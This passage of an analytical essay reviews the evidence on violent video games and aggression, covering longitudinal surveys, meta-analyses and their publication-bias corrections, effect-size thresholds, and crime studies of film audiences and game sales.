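Within individuals, an increase in game violence did not significantly predict later aggression at any wave. The three estimates for physical aggression were −0.02, −0.08 and 0.06. Lacko and colleagues described most of their null estimates as negligible, but adopted a guideline under which 0.07 is a medium effect in this kind of model and 0.12 a large one. The interval around the last estimate ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so the results don't rule out a large effect by that guideline, though they don't indicate one either.

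The same model gave conflicting results on whether aggression leads to playing violent games. Increased physical aggression at wave 3 predicted playing more violent games at wave 4, but the same increase at wave 1 predicted playing less violent games at wave 2. Three of the study's 24 hypothesized within-person links were significant, when about one would be expected by chance, so I would not rely much on either result. Only 1,052 of the 3,010 participants remained at the fourth wave, and older participants were more likely to drop out.

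Teng and Bushman (2026), in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*, reanalyzed the data after raising six objections, including the amount of missing data, the number of variables in the model and the measurement of violent play. (Bushman also worked on the General Aggression Model and the *Minecraft* experiment.) They used smaller models and a different exposure score, which combined the average violence of a participant's games with playing time. They found a strong positive between-person association between violent games and aggression. The within-person association was negative, as it was for Anna and Ben. Adolescents were less aggressive after playing more violent games than usual. However, more violent play predicted lower cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel.

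No method of scoring exposure to violent games is perfect. Someone who plays two extremely violent games (5 and 5) and a mild one (1) averages 3.7, which is lower than a person whose only game scores 4. Using the highest score avoids this but treats an occasional hour of a gory game like a daily habit. The survey had not asked how long participants spent on each game, so the scores could not be multiplied by playing time, which might have worked better.

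Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (*Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, 2026) replied by rerunning the models with the highest score, the sum, the average, and the average multiplied by time. Some results changed, and they concede that their findings are "not fully robust" to the choice of score. But no version consistently showed violent games leading to more aggression or less empathy. The empathy effect Teng and Bushman had reported disappeared when the model held all the links equal across waves, and also when it included aggression at the first wave.

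They also found an apparent error in Teng and Bushman's file. One participant's games scored 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the file lists 4. Across all participants, the file's averages correlated only about 0.88 with the correct ones. Teng and Bushman had not published the code that calculated the file's averages, so nobody else could trace the cause. Until someone explains the discrepancy, results that depend on those averages deserve little weight.

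Although the two sides draw different conclusions, their findings are similar. Both found that adolescents who play violent games more are more aggressive than those who play them less, and neither found that individual adolescents become more aggressive after playing them more. They disagree about which of these comparisons tests the theory. According to Lacko and colleagues, Teng and Bushman argue that a study of adolescents starts "mid-stream", after years of play have already had their effect, so the effect appears as a stable difference between people.

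Teng and Bushman's explanation could be true, since an 11-year-old may have played violent games for half their life. Lacko and colleagues answer that the older participants, who have played for more years, should then show a different pattern from the younger ones, and neither analysis found one. Their answer is reasonable but not decisive, because the effect could level off before age 11. However, a shared cause would produce the same stable difference, so the Czech data can't distinguish between the two explanations. A study that could do so would have to start before children play violent games, probably at age 4 or 5.

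Lacko and colleagues have a stronger complaint about the negative within-person result. They report that Teng and Bushman related it to catharsis, the idea that acting out violence releases aggression, which Bushman has rejected in other work. If defenders of the General Aggression Model can treat an increase, a decrease or no change in aggression as consistent with the model, no longitudinal study can count against it.

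### Recorded play

All of these studies rely on people's memory of what they played. Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022), in *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect*, instead used the publishers' server records for 2,580 players of *Apex Legends* and *Outriders*. The players answered three surveys two weeks apart, and the researchers fitted a random-intercept model to see whether extra play came before extra anger.

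On a 7-point scale, an extra hour of play a day predicted a drop in anger of about 0.01 points for *Apex Legends* and 0.02 for *Outriders*. These estimates are quite uncertain. At the upper end of the uncertainty interval for *Apex Legends*, playing 1.6 hours a day more than usual would raise anger by half a point, which a player might well notice.

The records solve the problem of measuring play, but the study otherwise provides little evidence about children. The players' average age was 33, and 90 percent were men. Fewer than 3 percent of the people the publishers invited agreed to take part, and most of those in the final sample had dropped out by the third survey. The study measured its outcome with a single question about feeling angry, and an angry player may never harm anyone. Everyone played a shooter, so the study could compare more play with less but not violent games with nonviolent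 ones. Linking the same kind of records to parents' or teachers' reports of teenagers' behavior would be much more useful.

### Studies that did find an effect

Greitemeyer (2019), in *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, surveyed 2,502 American adults online, 980 of whom answered again six months later. Participants' own violent gaming did not significantly predict their later aggression (beta −0.07), but their friends' violent gaming did (0.09), even after Greitemeyer controlled for participants' own gaming and earlier aggression.

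Greitemeyer interprets this as contagion, in which games make the friends aggressive and the friends then make the participant aggressive. But the same data did not show that participants who played violent games were more aggressive themselves. Greitemeyer attributes that to a crude measure of violent play (a single question) and to the small size of the typical effect. The study also relied on participants to describe their friends, who were not surveyed. Participants who rated themselves as aggressive tended to rate their friends as aggressive too (a correlation of 0.69), so some of the apparent contagion may reflect only how people see their friends.

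A three-wave study of Chinese adolescents by Teng and colleagues in 2019 is better evidence for an effect. According to Lacko and colleagues' summary, when a teenager's violent play increased, that teenager's aggression tended to increase too. They point out that the teenagers rated the violence of their own games. This is less of a problem when a study tracks changes within each person than in an ordinary survey, because exaggerating by the same amount every time doesn't affect the measured change. But the ratings could still distort the result if teenagers see their games as more violent during angry periods. The Chinese and Czech results conflict, and it is hard to say why because the studies differ in culture, measures and timing.

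### Choosing the measures first

A large survey gives researchers even more choices than a noise-blast experiment. Przybylski and Weinstein found that three papers on one survey of young people in Singapore had scored violent play differently. One combined three questions into a single score, reverse-scoring the question about how often players help each other. Another used four questions, two of them new, and made separate violent and nonviolent scores. The third used four unspecified questions.

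The researchers found a similarly tempting result in their own data. They had asked teenagers how far they agreed with the statement "I spend a lot of time playing video games", but only as a check on their measure of playing time. The answers correlated at 0.25 with carers' ratings of aggression, three times the correlation for violent play. The researchers write that they might have built the paper around this result if they had not registered a plan.

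Przybylski and Weinstein registered in advance the controls that their critics object to. The critics chose their new measures after they knew the original result from the same data. That doesn't make the measures wrong, but readers have less reason to trust a positive result based on them than if the critics had named them in advance.

A registered report lets critics object before the data exist. At that stage, a reviewer of Przybylski and Weinstein's plan suggested also scoring games by age rating, and they added that analysis. If a defender of the General Aggression Model had objected to the four aggression scores then, the plan could have included the analysis both with and without them, and neither side could have accused the other of choosing an analysis after seeing the data.

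## Meta-analyses and the quarrel over small effects

In a survey of 1,000 teenagers, a correlation of 0.08 is barely distinguishable from zero. Combining twenty such surveys makes it easy to distinguish, which is the main reason for a meta-analysis. Analysts convert every result to the same unit and take an average that gives larger studies more weight. A fixed-effect average assumes that all the studies estimate one true effect and that their results differ only by chance. A random-effects average allows the true effect to vary, for instance between 9-year-olds and 19-year-olds, and weights the studies more evenly.

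Averaging studies reduces chance errors but not errors that most of the studies share. If teenagers in most surveys exaggerate both their gaming and their fights, averaging the results will give a more precise estimate that still includes the exaggeration.

### Four estimates

The current argument goes back to a 2010 meta-analysis by Craig Anderson and colleagues, *Violent Video Game Effects on Aggression, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior*. They pooled more than 130 papers, including experiments, one-time surveys and longitudinal studies, and reported a correlation of about 0.2 between violent games and aggressive behavior. One admirer wrote that they were "nailing the coffin shut" on doubts about the effect. Ferguson and Kilburn replied in *Much Ado About Nothing* that several earlier meta-analyses had found little effect on the outcomes closest to serious aggression. Ferguson also complained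 that Anderson's team had missed published studies with null results.

Most earlier studies had used college students, so Ferguson (2015), in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?*, kept to children and adolescents, and found an average correlation of 0.06 between games and aggression. Other researchers doubted Ferguson's methods, so *Angry Birds, Angry Children, and Angry Meta-Analysts* reanalyzed the data with a different statistical model and correlations adjusted for other factors. The results were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.055 for violent games and 0.062 for all video games, which is a problem for the view that the violent content does the harm.

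*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled only longitudinal studies, which had followed young people for between three months and four years. Every estimate controlled for aggression at the start. Two years later, Drummond and colleagues repeated the analysis with a preregistered plan and several newer studies.

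| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Estimate for aggression | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues (2010) | More than 130 papers of all designs, about 130,000 people | *r* about 0.2 | Violent games increase aggression |
| Ferguson (2015) | 101 studies of children and adolescents | *r* = 0.06 | Influence is minimal |
| Prescott and colleagues (2018) | 24 longitudinal studies, over 17,000 people | beta about 0.11, or 0.08 with all available controls | Violent play predicts more physical aggression later |
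| Drummond and colleagues (2020) | 28 longitudinal samples, about 21,000 people | *r* = 0.059, or 0.012 in the 10 samples with most best practices | No meaningful long-term link |

A more recent meta-analysis, *Relationship of Digital Game Addiction with Aggression and Anger*, covers compulsive play instead of violent content, so its results don't belong in the table.

The estimates in the last two rows are close, although the rows appear to contradict each other. With all controls included, Prescott and colleagues' random-effects estimate was 0.078, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.053 to 0.102. Drummond and colleagues' estimate was 0.059, with an interval from 0.034 to 0.084, so the two intervals overlap for most of their length. Drummond and colleagues describe the drop from 0.078 to 0.059 as a 43 percent reduction in explained variance. That figure is correct, but it compares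 the squares of the estimates, which makes the change look bigger than the drop of about a quarter in the estimate itself.

The press release from Prescott's university, Dartmouth, oversold the result in the other direction. *Children's Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018) described the researchers who dispute the effect as "a vocal minority". Ferguson, the best known of them, had already published an estimate of 0.06. Scientific American reported at the time that he disputed whether an effect of 0.08 means anything, since it accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in aggression.

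Drummond and colleagues also found that some of Prescott and colleagues' figures were higher than those in the original studies, and that others differed from what the original researchers sent them. In one case nobody could check the figure because the data had been lost. Drummond and colleagues acknowledge that Prescott and colleagues may have requested special analyses. The American Psychological Association's own meta-analysis later proved hard to reproduce too.

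### Guessing at the unpublished studies

Because nobody can count the experiments that researchers did not publish, analysts look for traces of them in the published results. Each method relies on a different trace.

Trim and fill starts with a plot of study results against study size. The analyst removes the small studies with unusually strong results until the plot is symmetrical, finds the new center, then restores the removed studies and adds an invented mirror image of each.

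Regression methods, such as the pair known as PET-PEESE, draw a line through the same plot. Suppose that experiments with 25 participants find an average correlation of 0.35 and experiments with 100 participants find 0.20. Their standard errors, which measure how far chance typically throws off a result, are about 0.20 and 0.10. The line reaches 0.05 at a standard error of zero, meaning an infinitely large study, and this is the corrected estimate. But the small experiments may have found larger effects because they were different, perhaps by using bloodier games, and in that case the correction goes too far.

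A p-curve includes only the statistically significant results. When an effect is real, many more p-values fall below 0.01 than between 0.04 and 0.05. When there is no effect, they spread evenly. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests that researchers tried different analyses until one gave a significant result, a practice called p-hacking.

Selection models represent publication bias directly. They specify how likely a nonsignificant result is to be published compared with a significant one, then estimate the average effect that would have produced the literature we see.

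Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder applied several of these methods to Anderson and colleagues' data in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* (2017). Anderson and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.21 for aggressive behavior in experiments and little evidence of publication bias. Hilgard and colleagues found that effects were smaller in larger samples and that suspiciously many p-values fell between 0.01 and 0.05. Trim and fill lowered the estimate only to 0.18, but the p-curve method lowered it to 0.08. Overall, they put the effect at 0.15 at most and possibly as little as 0.02.

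The difference affects how many participants an experiment needs. If the effect is 0.21, a researcher needs about 140 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a one-tailed test. If it is 0.08, the researcher needs about 960. Four out of five of the experiments that Anderson and colleagues had rated best had fewer than 140.

Anderson and Bushman wrote a reply with Sven Kepes, a specialist in publication bias. They removed outliers, used a random-effects version of trim and fill, averaged the five most precise studies, and fitted a selection model. Many of these adjustments gave results close to the original. They conceded that selective publishing had distorted what the field knew, but thought it had inflated the effects only modestly.

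Both sides had the same studies, so their disagreement was about how the bias arose. Kepes and colleagues chose the publication probabilities for their selection model in advance instead of estimating them from the data. If nonsignificant results were less likely to be published than they assumed, their correction was too weak. P-hacking is a worse problem for them, because a researcher who rescores the noise blasts until p drops below 0.05 publishes an inflated effect and leaves no missing study to restore. Hilgard also pointed out that trim and fill is known to undercorrect, and that even the most precise studies had been selected for publication in the same way.

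The low estimates are also open to question. Maya Mathur, then a statistician at Harvard, objected that p-values behave differently when the true effect varies from study to study, as it seems to here, and that a correction that ignores this can mislead. Mathur's preferred selection model allows for this variation and uses the data to estimate how strongly publication favors significant results. It gave 0.14 for Anderson and colleagues' studies, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.16. But that figure pools the experiments with surveys, whose correlation Hilgard and colleagues had not challenged, so it doesn't vindicate the estimate of 0.21 for experiments alone. Nobody now defends the claim that the experiments were free of bias, and no available method can determine where the short-term effect lies between 0.02 and 0.15.

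The longitudinal studies seem less affected by publication bias. Neither Prescott and colleagues nor Drummond and colleagues found signs of it, and the regression correction moved Drummond and colleagues' estimate only from 0.059 to 0.060. This is somewhat reassuring, but the tests check for missing small studies. They would probably not detect whether researchers with a large survey had chosen the scoring method that gave the strongest result.

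### Which studies are the good ones?

If study quality varies, the obvious step is to look at the best studies separately. Anderson and colleagues found larger effects when they did this, but Drummond and colleagues found almost none.

The researchers disagreed about what made a study good. Anderson and colleagues asked, among other things, whether the comparison group had played a game without much violence. *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses* uses this criterion as an example of how subjective such coding can be, because people disagree about which games are violent, as in the objection to calling *Minecraft* a violent game. Hilgard and colleagues found that the best-practice filter had excluded nearly all the nonsignificant results from the behavioral experiments. The larger effect in the "better" experiments could therefore reflect publication bias that the filter had made worse.

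Drummond and colleagues gave each longitudinal study up to six points. It earned one each for:

- a standardized measure of aggression, which researchers can't rescore to taste
- a clinically validated measure, one that has been checked against outcomes such as arrests or conduct disorder
- violence ratings that didn't come from the players themselves
- more than one respondent, such as a parent and a child
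- controls for sex and earlier aggression
- preregistration

Studies that scored more points found smaller effects. The 17 samples with a standardized aggression measure averaged 0.026, and the 11 without one averaged 0.113. The 10 samples that scored three points or more averaged 0.012, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.034.

The skeptics' best evidence is that looser measures went with stronger correlations. Poor measurement normally weakens a correlation, because it adds random error. The opposite pattern is what one would expect if researchers had some freedom to choose the scoring that favored their hypothesis.

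This evidence isn't conclusive. The comparison across scores was preregistered, but the cut at three points was exploratory. Only two of the 28 studies were themselves preregistered, so that item hardly distinguished the studies. A study earned two points just for using the Child Behavior Checklist. Because that questionnaire is designed to detect clinical problems, it may miss the shoving and threats that violent games would most plausibly affect. In that case, the smaller correlation would partly reflect a difference in what was measured.

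Drummond and colleagues also checked whether each paper's literature review cited any work that conflicted with its hypothesis. Papers that cited none had an average effect of 0.114, compared with 0.032 for the rest. Drummond and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers' expectations influence results. That may be so, but the papers that cited no conflicting work also tended to use weaker measures, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

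Neither age nor the number of relevant controls made a difference to the estimates. Longer follow-ups had slightly smaller effects, which counts against the idea that harm builds up over the years. Prescott and colleagues had found some evidence that effects grew with longer follow-ups, but only with the fixed-effect model, which suits such varied studies less well. They had also reported the largest effects in White samples and no significant effect in Hispanic ones. Drummond and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the measures used, since most of the Hispanic samples came from Laredo, Texas, where the researchers used the clinical checklists.

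### The share of effects above zero

Drummond and colleagues warn against treating their average as the effect in any particular population. Chance doesn't explain about 64 percent of the variation between their studies, so the true effect probably differs from one setting to another. An average of 0.06 could combine some settings with no effect and others with an effect of 0.15.

Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele developed this point in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games* (2019). They thought the meta-analyses seemed to conflict partly because everyone compared average effects and whether they were statistically significant. They instead estimated how widely the true effects vary, after allowing for chance differences between samples, and used this to estimate what share are above zero and what share are above a size that might matter. In each meta-analysis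 they examined, they estimated that at least 80 percent of effects were positive, and most were small. In their view, the opposing sides had found much the same thing.

A reanalysis that corrected for publication bias estimated that practically all the effects in Anderson and colleagues' data were above zero, 76 percent were above 0.10 and 10 percent were above 0.20. Ferguson objected that this can't be right, since some of the studies had reported negative results. His objection is mistaken because the percentages describe the true effects behind the studies, and a small study of a truly positive effect will sometimes produce a negative result by chance.

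A better reason for caution appears when the same method is applied to Drummond and colleagues' two groups of samples. They report the spread of true effects in each, as a standard deviation, and if the effects are bell-shaped the shares follow:

| Aggression measure | Samples | Average | Spread | Share above 0 | Share above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized | 17 | 0.026 | 0.026 | About 84% | Under 1% |
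| Not standardized | 11 | 0.113 | 0.038 | Nearly 100% | About 63% |

These figures are rough, because estimating a spread well takes many studies. Still, at least 80 percent of effects are positive in both rows, even though the two rows would lead a parent or a developer to quite different views. The share of positive effects establishes the direction of the average study's result, but it can't be used to decide which row is right.

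In *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*, Drummond and Sauer argue that Mathur and VanderWeele wrongly assumed that the meta-analyses are equally rigorous and that even tiny effects are real. They say that Anderson and colleagues' experimental estimate, once corrected for bias, agrees with Ferguson's, and that both are tiny. They compare these effects with published results on extrasensory perception, which are also statistically significant and about as large.

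Mathur found the comparison unconvincing because psychic powers are so implausible that a small positive result barely supports them, while it is plausible that violent games make some people a little more aggressive. Mathur is right about that difference, but if extrasensory perception doesn't exist, then ordinary psychological methods can produce an effect of this size when there is no real one, which is a problem for small effects on any subject. Mathur and VanderWeele claimed only to have shown that the meta-analyses conflict less than people think, not to have fixed the methodological faults.

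Mathur had the stronger case on two other points. Drummond and Sauer gave priority to experiments because random assignment removes confounding. Mathur doubted that we can learn much about ordinary life from a half-hour session followed by a measure such as how much hot sauce someone serves a stranger, and suggested that a careful comparison of violent and nonviolent young people might be more informative. Mathur also refused to dismiss effects just because they are small, since so many people play violent games that a slight effect on each can add up.

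### Where to draw the line

People arguing over the smallest effect that matters mix up two questions. One is whether an effect of a given size is big enough to care about, and the other is whether a result of that size is likely to be real, given how these studies are done.

Drummond and colleagues defend their preregistered minimum of 0.10 on both grounds. They doubt that anything smaller would noticeably change behavior, and they think that exaggerated answers, participants guessing the hypothesis and flexible scoring could easily produce a correlation of 0.05 by themselves. They cite what the psychologist Paul Meehl called the "crud factor", the tendency of nearly everything to correlate slightly with everything else in a large enough sample. Other researchers have found links of similar size between teenagers' mental health and eating potatoes or wearing glasses. Johannes Breuer, a German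 psychologist who studies games, told Scientific American that effects below 0.1 are usually considered trivial.

On the other side, the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer have argued that even an effect size of 0.05 can be important if it accumulates, as long as it is reliably estimated. Drummond and colleagues say that the effects in violent-game research are not reliably estimated. Most of the ten or twelve preregistered studies they knew of had found no effect.

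The General Aggression Model doesn't help settle whether such small effects matter. As Lacko and colleagues complain, its defenders speak of practical significance, but the theory has no criterion for it and doesn't predict how large the effects should be.

Whether the overall average of 0.059 passes depends on the threshold. It falls short of 0.10 and well short of the 0.2 that one of the paper's reviewers wanted, but it exceeds the 0.04 that another proposed, although its interval extends slightly below 0.04. Ferguson had also once suggested 0.20, a standard that would disqualify nearly everything in the field. For the 10 samples with most best practices, the choice of threshold makes no difference, because the upper end of their interval is 0.034, below even the most lenient threshold. The argument about thresholds therefore matters only to readers who don't trust that group of studies.

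How much aggression is acceptable depends on what the aggression consists of and what people would have to give up to prevent it, so no one can determine it from a statistical threshold.

### Extra aggressive teenagers per thousand

The correlations are easier to understand as numbers of people. Suppose half of teenagers have high exposure to violent games and half have low exposure. A teenager counts as highly aggressive if they score above the cutoff for the top 2 percent of the low-exposure group, so by definition 20 in every 1,000 low-exposure teenagers are highly aggressive.

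Now suppose that the correlation between group and aggression is 0.08, that games cause all of it, and that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same shape. A correlation of 0.08 means the high-exposure average is about 0.16 standard deviations above the low-exposure average. The line for high aggression, which was 2.05 standard deviations above the low-exposure average, is therefore only 1.89 above the high-exposure average. On a bell curve, 2.9 percent of people lie beyond that point, which makes about 29 highly aggressive teenagers per 1,000 instead of 20.

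The same steps work for the other correlations in the dispute:

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Difference (*d*) | Extra highly aggressive teenagers per 1,000 exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | Longitudinal samples with most best practices | 0.02 | About 1 |
| 0.04 | Most lenient reviewer's minimum | 0.08 | About 4 |
| 0.059 | All longitudinal samples, 2020 | 0.12 | About 6 |
| 0.08 | Longitudinal studies with all controls, 2018 | 0.16 | About 9 |
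| 0.10 | Preregistered minimum | 0.20 | About 12 |
| 0.20 | Strictest reviewer's minimum | 0.41 | About 30 |

Seen this way, an effect of 0.08 is harder to dismiss as "less than 1 percent of the variation". Among a million highly exposed teenagers, it would mean about 9,000 more in the highly aggressive range. Ferguson calls this kind of multiplication speculative. The multiplication is fine if the effect is real, but it can't show whether the effect is real. With an effect of 0.012, the figure drops to about 1,200, with an interval that includes zero.

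The estimate depends mostly on how much of the link is causal. If games cause half of the 0.08 and family trouble or temperament accounts for the rest, the 9 becomes 4. In the Czech surveys, the link appeared when adolescents were compared with one another, but not when the same adolescent was followed over time. That is a reason to think the causal part could be much less than half.

The assumption of a bell curve affects the result almost as much. Most teenagers score near the bottom of an aggression questionnaire and a few score very high, so the real curve is lopsided. The calculation also assumes that games raise everyone's score by the same amount. The number of extra teenagers over the line could be several times larger if games affect only those already close to it, or zero if they affect only the least aggressive. The 2 percent line is arbitrary as well. With a 10 percent line, a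 correlation of 0.08 gives about 31 extra teenagers per 1,000.

The calculation also makes two smaller assumptions about the correlation. It treats the longitudinal figures, which are regression coefficients, as simple correlations, and it compares two groups although the studies measured exposure on a scale. Splitting that scale down the middle loses information and would lower the 9 to about 7. Because the studies controlled for earlier aggression, the result covers only the months or years of follow-up. A content default would have a smaller effect still, because it would change only part of a teenager's exposure.

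Washington State Magazine's *the evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression* gives hitting someone and being sent to the principal for fighting as examples of what Prescott and colleagues' studies counted, so it is possible that none of the extra 9 injured anyone. Parents and schools have reason to care about such behavior, but a high score on such a questionnaire is not violence. No meta-analysis in the table estimates an effect on stabbings or shootings.

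Ferguson also replies that anyone who says a tiny effect matters because millions of people play violent games should be willing to look for it at that scale, in crime figures.

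## Crime figures and natural experiments

The crime figures appear at first to support Ferguson. Scientific American reported that the estimated US murder rate in 2025 was 4.1 per 100,000 people, the same as in 1955, and that the violent crime rate fell by 49 percent between 1993 and 2022. Violent games spread over the same years. In a late 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 85 percent of American teenagers said they played video games, and more than half of all respondents said at least some of their games had violent imagery. Ferguson asks why Americans commit so little violent crime when they play more violent games than ever. Bushman answers that without the games, crime rates "would be even lower."

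### What a national trend can show

Bushman's claim is about a United States without violent games, which nobody can observe. In 2022 the violent crime rate was 51 percent of its 1993 level. If violent games had raised the 2022 rate by 5 percent, it would have been about 49 percent of the 1993 level without them. Policing, incomes, drug use and the age of the population all changed over those three decades, and nobody can measure their effects precisely enough to detect a difference of two percentage points.

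The trend does count against a huge effect. If games had doubled violent crime, other factors would have had to cut it by about three-quarters to produce the actual fall. Bushman doesn't claim a huge effect, but his reply is weak because it would fit any trend.

Choosing a different statistic can also reverse the argument, because active-shooter incidents rose while games were spreading. The Journalist's Resource cites FBI figures showing an average of 16.4 incidents a year between 2007 and 2013, more than 150 percent above the rate for 2000 to 2006.

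Reason's *Video Correlation* describes a study that found no relation between annual game sales and violent crime over 33 years, even when crime was measured up to four years after the sales. The monthly figures are a little more informative. Months with high sales had fewer aggravated assaults but not fewer homicides. Homicides tended to fall in the months after the release of popular games rated M ("Mature", for ages 17 and over). The researchers hadn't expected these decreases, and the pattern is too inconsistent to show that games prevent crime.

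### Violent films and weekend assaults

A better comparison is between periods when many people watch violent films and periods when few do. The audience jumps when a hit opens and shrinks within two or three weeks, mostly for reasons unrelated to crime, which is why economists call this a natural experiment.

Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, compared film audiences with about 2.3 million assaults that US police recorded on weekends from 1995 to 2004. They used a website's 0-to-10 violence ratings, counting films rated 8 or more (such as *Hannibal*) as strongly violent and films rated 5 to 7 (such as *Spider-Man*) as mildly violent. The weekend audience for strongly violent films ranged from almost nobody to 12 million people.

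At first, larger cinema audiences seemed to coincide with more assaults, even when the films were nonviolent. This was because both cinema visits and assaults rise in summer and on holidays. Once Dahl and DellaVigna controlled for the day of the year and for holidays, larger audiences were associated with fewer assaults.

Rain was another problem, since it fills cinemas and empties streets. They added weather controls and also predicted each film's audience from its audience the following weekend, which a wet Saturday this week shouldn't affect. They then estimated how assaults changed for each additional million viewers:

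| Films | Noon to 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. to midnight | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly violent | −0.3% | −1.3% | −1.9% |
| Mildly violent | 0.0% | −1.1% | −2.1% |
| Nonviolent | +0.2% | −0.6% | −0.6% |

Only the evening and night figures for violent films are statistically significant. They add up to about 1,000 fewer assaults on an average weekend. Assaults didn't rise on the following Monday and Tuesday or over the next three weeks, so offenders weren't simply postponing them.

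### The time-use effect

Dahl and DellaVigna's explanation is that men can't fight in the street while they are watching a film, and it has little to do with the film's content. Young men commit more assaults than other people and also favor violent films, so a violent hit takes more potential offenders off the street than a romantic comedy does. They also come out sober, because almost no American cinemas served alcohol at the time. Their sobriety would explain why the drop in assaults continued after midnight and was about 1.5 times as large for assaults involving alcohol or drugs.

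All of this can be true even if violent content is harmful. Suppose that 100 violence-prone young men would get into 10 fights if they spent the evening in a bar, 4 if they saw a comedy and 5 if they saw a violent film. A laboratory experiment would find harm because it compares the violent film with the comedy, while a crime study would find a benefit because it mostly compares the film with the bar.

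Dahl and DellaVigna tried to separate the two effects. They expected each million viewers of the most violent films to reduce night-time assaults by 3.1 percent, based on how strongly young men prefer those films, but the actual reduction was 1.9 percent. The 1.2-point difference could be a harmful effect of the content. This estimate is only suggestive (p = 0.08), and it assumes that violent people choose films much as young male reviewers on a film website do. The difference could also come from whom viewers go with. As Dahl and DellaVigna point out, a man might see a mildly violent film with his girlfriend and a very violent one with his drinking friends.

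The time-use explanation also depends on the strong assumption that violent people are heavily overrepresented in the audience for violent films. If they were no more likely than others to attend, a million viewers would reduce evening assaults by only about 0.17 percent. To produce the observed drop of 1.3 percent, they would have to be overrepresented by a factor of nearly eight. Household spending diaries suggest a factor of about three for single men under 30, but that figure comes from an average of four such households a day. The rest would have to come from the more violent men within each age group choosing violent films, which is plausible, but nobody measured it.

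The crime data also have gaps, because they came from police agencies that covered 4 percent of the US population in 1995 and 22 percent by 2005, and none of the largest cities. *Advertising, Movies and Crime* analyzed local markets separately and found that violent crime rose in some, fell in others and didn't change in the rest. Chance would produce some of that variation, but the 1,000-assault figure is less certain than it looks. For offenders aged 17 to 20, the youngest group that Dahl and DellaVigna examined separately, the decrease was not statistically significant.

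For a developer, the effect of a strict default depends largely on what teenagers would do instead of viewing the violent content. A ban on violent films might send some of the audience to bars, but a teenager whose chatbot tones down a knife fight will probably stay at the screen. The right comparison is therefore between the violent film and the comedy. The overall fall in assaults is a poor argument against a strict default unless the default makes teenagers stop using the chatbot and go out.

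### Game sales

People can spend far longer on a game than on a film. *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward, 2016) compared sales of the 30 best-selling games with two sets of national crime records from 2005 to 2011. It found no evidence that violent games increased crime, and "perhaps a decrease."

*Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime* (2011), a working paper, used review scores to separate the effect of games from influences such as bad weather, which can affect both gaming and crime. A good review sells more copies of a game but gives nobody a reason to commit or avoid an assault, so the researchers looked at the part of sales that reviews predicted. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Study Finds Violent Games Reduce Violence* (2013) quotes their estimate that a 1 percent rise in violent game sales goes with a fall of about 0.03 percent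 in violent crime. At the average sales growth of 9.6 percent a year, that would mean almost 0.3 percent fewer violent crimes annually.

The working paper attributes the decrease in crime to time use, although Rock Paper Shotgun took the proposed explanation to be catharsis. Nonviolent games were also associated with less crime, which fits time use better than a release of aggression through violent play. As in the film study, the researchers found signs that violent content worked against the decrease. In *Video Games Contribute to Crime Rate Reduction*, a press release from the German economic research institute ZEW, Engelstätter said that regulating violent content could reduce aggression in the long term but would probably raise crime in the short term.

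The main weakness is that the industry published only national sales figures, so the researchers couldn't compare a city where a game sold well with one where it didn't. People also don't always play a game in the week they buy it.

Other researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. *Violent Video Games and Crime*, by Impink, Kielty and colleagues, examined best-selling games released between 2006 and 2011. It found that overall crime rose in the weeks after M-rated releases, by 8 percent among young people and 2 percent among adults, but found no such rise after nonviolent releases. *Does video game violence decrease violent crime?*, a thesis by Jiranaphawiboon using sales from 2005 to 2014, found fewer assaults by young men in weeks when intensely violent games sold well. These results could both be true, because overall crime includes theft, but neither the General Aggression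 Model nor the time-use effect predicts more theft and fewer assaults.

Release timing may again be part of the problem. *Is it only a game?* (Suziedelyte, 2021) found that more than half of the best-selling M-rated games come out in autumn, mostly in October and November. With so few major releases so close together, the result can depend heavily on how researchers adjust for the season. The comparison with nonviolent games strengthens the case made by Impink and colleagues, because an ordinary autumn rise in crime should also follow nonviolent games released then. Their result is a good reason not to claim that games reduce crime among young people.

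### Game releases and boys' behavior

Police never hear about most of what children do to each other, so Suziedelyte used a national survey of families instead. It provided 3,111 observations of boys aged 8 to 18 from three rounds of interviews, which began in 2002, 2007 and 2014. Only some of the boys happened to be interviewed soon after a popular M-rated game came out. The survey measured something much closer to violence than a noise blast. Boys aged 12 and over reported whether they had hurt someone in the past six months badly enough to need bandages or a doctor, and 18 percent said they had.

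Suziedelyte first estimated how releases affected playing time, using diaries that listed the boys' activities for a day. Boys played 15 to 20 minutes more per weekday, but only four to five months after a release, perhaps because they had to wait for lower prices or persuade their parents. Suziedelyte then tested whether boys with more predicted playing time were more violent.

An extra hour of video games a day was associated with a 17.8-percentage-point drop in the share of boys who had hurt someone, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Suziedelyte had concluded in an earlier working paper that violence "in fact, decreases" after a game's release, but the published version reports only that there is no evidence of an increase.

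It also states that the data rule out, with 90 percent confidence, an increase of more than 1.1 percentage points. That limit is low only because the estimate is far below zero, not because the estimate is precise. By a rough calculation, the standard error is nearly 12 points, so a study like this would more often than not fail to detect a true increase of 20 points.

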